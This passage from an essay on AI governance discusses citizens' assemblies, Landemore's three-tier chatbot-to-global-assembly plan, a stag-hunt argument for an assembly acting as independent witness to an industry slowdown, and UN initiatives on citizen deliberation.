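Meta's forums and Anthropic's exercise are both at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing beforehand how it would accept or reject the public's principles. A company can go higher, since Meta already treats its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts as binding, although nobody designed the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level for every decision. If the members are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process only makes a poor decision harder to undo.

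If a citizens' assembly's authority rests on a company's promise, the company can usually withdraw it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, raises the same problem about a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and paying for. They modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, which a government agency oversees, but nobody would oversee the new body.

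### Landemore's three tiers

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for using lotteries to govern AI. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to start with assemblies in every country, so she proposed three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

The first tier is a consultation through chatbots. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Gemini has over 900 million, so the companies could ask a large part of humanity what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, so that a text would exist even if AI moves faster than expected. The draft would show where regions disagreed. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online and correct or replace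 what the models had written. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. The comparison is less comforting than she intends, because women waited a very long time for that correction, and she wants to start with chatbots because there may be little time.

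She expects the finished constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments face some consequences for flouting. She adds that states and companies that refused to join could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. Such penalties would work on a small country that buys its chips abroad, but they would have little effect on the countries and companies that control the supply, which the constitution most needs to restrain.

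### An assembly as witness

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise within hours. Later that month Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such agreement would not stop the AI race, because each company fears its rivals and the United States and China fear each other.

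They compare the situation to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and leaves only after losing faith in the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each company, racing is worth 1 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above one in three. If it has five rivals, each independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.328. That is just below the threshold, so the company should race even though each rival will probably slow down.

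Better information about rivals could therefore be enough to change what everyone does, without a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can verify, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brought in and who apply limits the company set. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Its members would still depend on evaluators for the technical facts, so they could add impartiality but could not make up for a bad inspection.

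The argument assumes that every government prefers a shared slowdown to winning alone. A government that doesn't would have a reason to speed up if it had proof that its rivals had slowed down. Some officials do talk as if winning matters most. Austin quotes one at the US Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". It is also unclear whether the US government would trust a global assembly as a witness. If the assembly mirrored the world's population, about one member in 25 would be American and one in six Chinese, and the Chinese members might not feel free to speak against their government.

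### What members can judge

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue 2026) responds to the objection that 40 or 100 people chosen by lottery cannot understand advanced AI by dividing the work between assemblies, specialists and officials. It argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires specialists and quick answers, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly set beforehand.

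This is a sensible division, and close to the one Dewey drew between investigating and judging what the findings mean. It works best when specialists agree. Members of an assembly might accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster and refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance without knowing how to calculate either figure. But if half the specialists believe the first figure and half the second, the members have to decide whom to believe, with 60 hours' preparation and witnesses chosen by someone else. Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty in their British example, where the organisers frame the question at the start and some members absorb the evidence better than others.

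Some people also worry that assemblies are too slow, especially those who fear that democracies will fall behind autocracies. Ovadya and colleagues reply that better-designed processes can be quicker, and that the point of competing with autocracies is to protect democratic values. DemocracyNext considers some delay useful because it allows time to consider safety. Taiwan went from assembly to law in two months, which is faster than most legislation, although the subject was narrow.

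### Is a lottery sample a public?

Two political scientists who build on Dewey object to assemblies for a different reason. They think a public consists of people who share a problem, organise around it and keep working together, so a group that meets for a few weekends is only a snapshot of one. Their first example is the argument over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, but later had to make room for patients and donors' families, and the groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The second example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and others. ISAIAH's members disagreed sharply when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but years of regular meetings had taught them to bargain, and they stayed together and won a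 large package of social legislation the following year.

Assembly members have no such history and no supporters to mobilise. If a government shelves their report, it does so after they have disbanded, whereas a coalition can try again at the next election. The two critics would keep assemblies in a supporting role and think long-lasting ones would do better.

Tang says that for each kind of AI risk, Taiwan's digital ministry now brings together "the relevant public", meaning the people harmed by that kind of system. This brings an assembly closer to Dewey's idea of a public, but the ministry still decides which harms count and whom to invite.

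A stronger defence of assemblies is that self-organised publics, such as the artists who fought image generators, leave out future victims and people who would each lose only a little. A lottery gives these people some chance of a voice even if they have not organised. That is a reason to have both lasting groups to press for action and an assembly to hear from people those groups do not represent.

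### Letting AI run the discussion

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can extend deliberation to tens of thousands of people by combining the results of many small groups. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) distinguish four tasks researchers have given language models: summarising what people say, finding or writing statements that many will support, predicting how a person would vote on proposals they have not seen, and moderating the discussion. They conclude that models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that where people are unequal and disagree deeply, parts of the process have value in themselves, and the losers can accept the result because the procedure is fair and transparent. They would use models outside government to help citizens find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

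In one experiment, a model wrote new statements on abortion policy from participants' answers, and 84% of people said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This shows that a model can describe opinions well, but not that the people described have heard each other's reasons or would agree to be governed by the result.

Taiwan's assembly suggests drawing a line between software whose work members can check and software whose work they can't. The software at each table showed transcripts, prompted quiet people to speak and cut interruptions short, all of which the members could see and complain about. Software also combined the proposals of the 44 tables, and no member could check the result firsthand because none had sat at every table. Landemore's first tier would depend on software to combine input from a billion people. She cites an investigation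 by The Economist which found that leading models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She relies on her later tiers to correct the bias, which they can do only if they take place.

### Citizens at the United Nations

The United Nations has given experts a more definite role than citizens. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel summarises evidence on AI in a yearly report but does not prescribe policy, which is close to the role Lippmann wanted for an intelligence bureau. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Neither reserves places for citizens chosen by lottery.

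A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI aims to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to this system. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper around the Dialogue's Geneva meeting in July 2026. At the end of that month it sent recommendations for the next meeting, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

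The possible designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) include a network of local dialogues that feed one global report, online platforms that recruit participants deliberately, and an expert body that pays existing assemblies to consider AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change might be paid to take up AI's environmental effects. This would be cheaper than starting a new assembly, and the members would already have the experience of working together that critics say short assemblies lack. Landemore would have the UN convene the global assembly that concludes her plan, so that the technology companies that began the process do not end up owning it.
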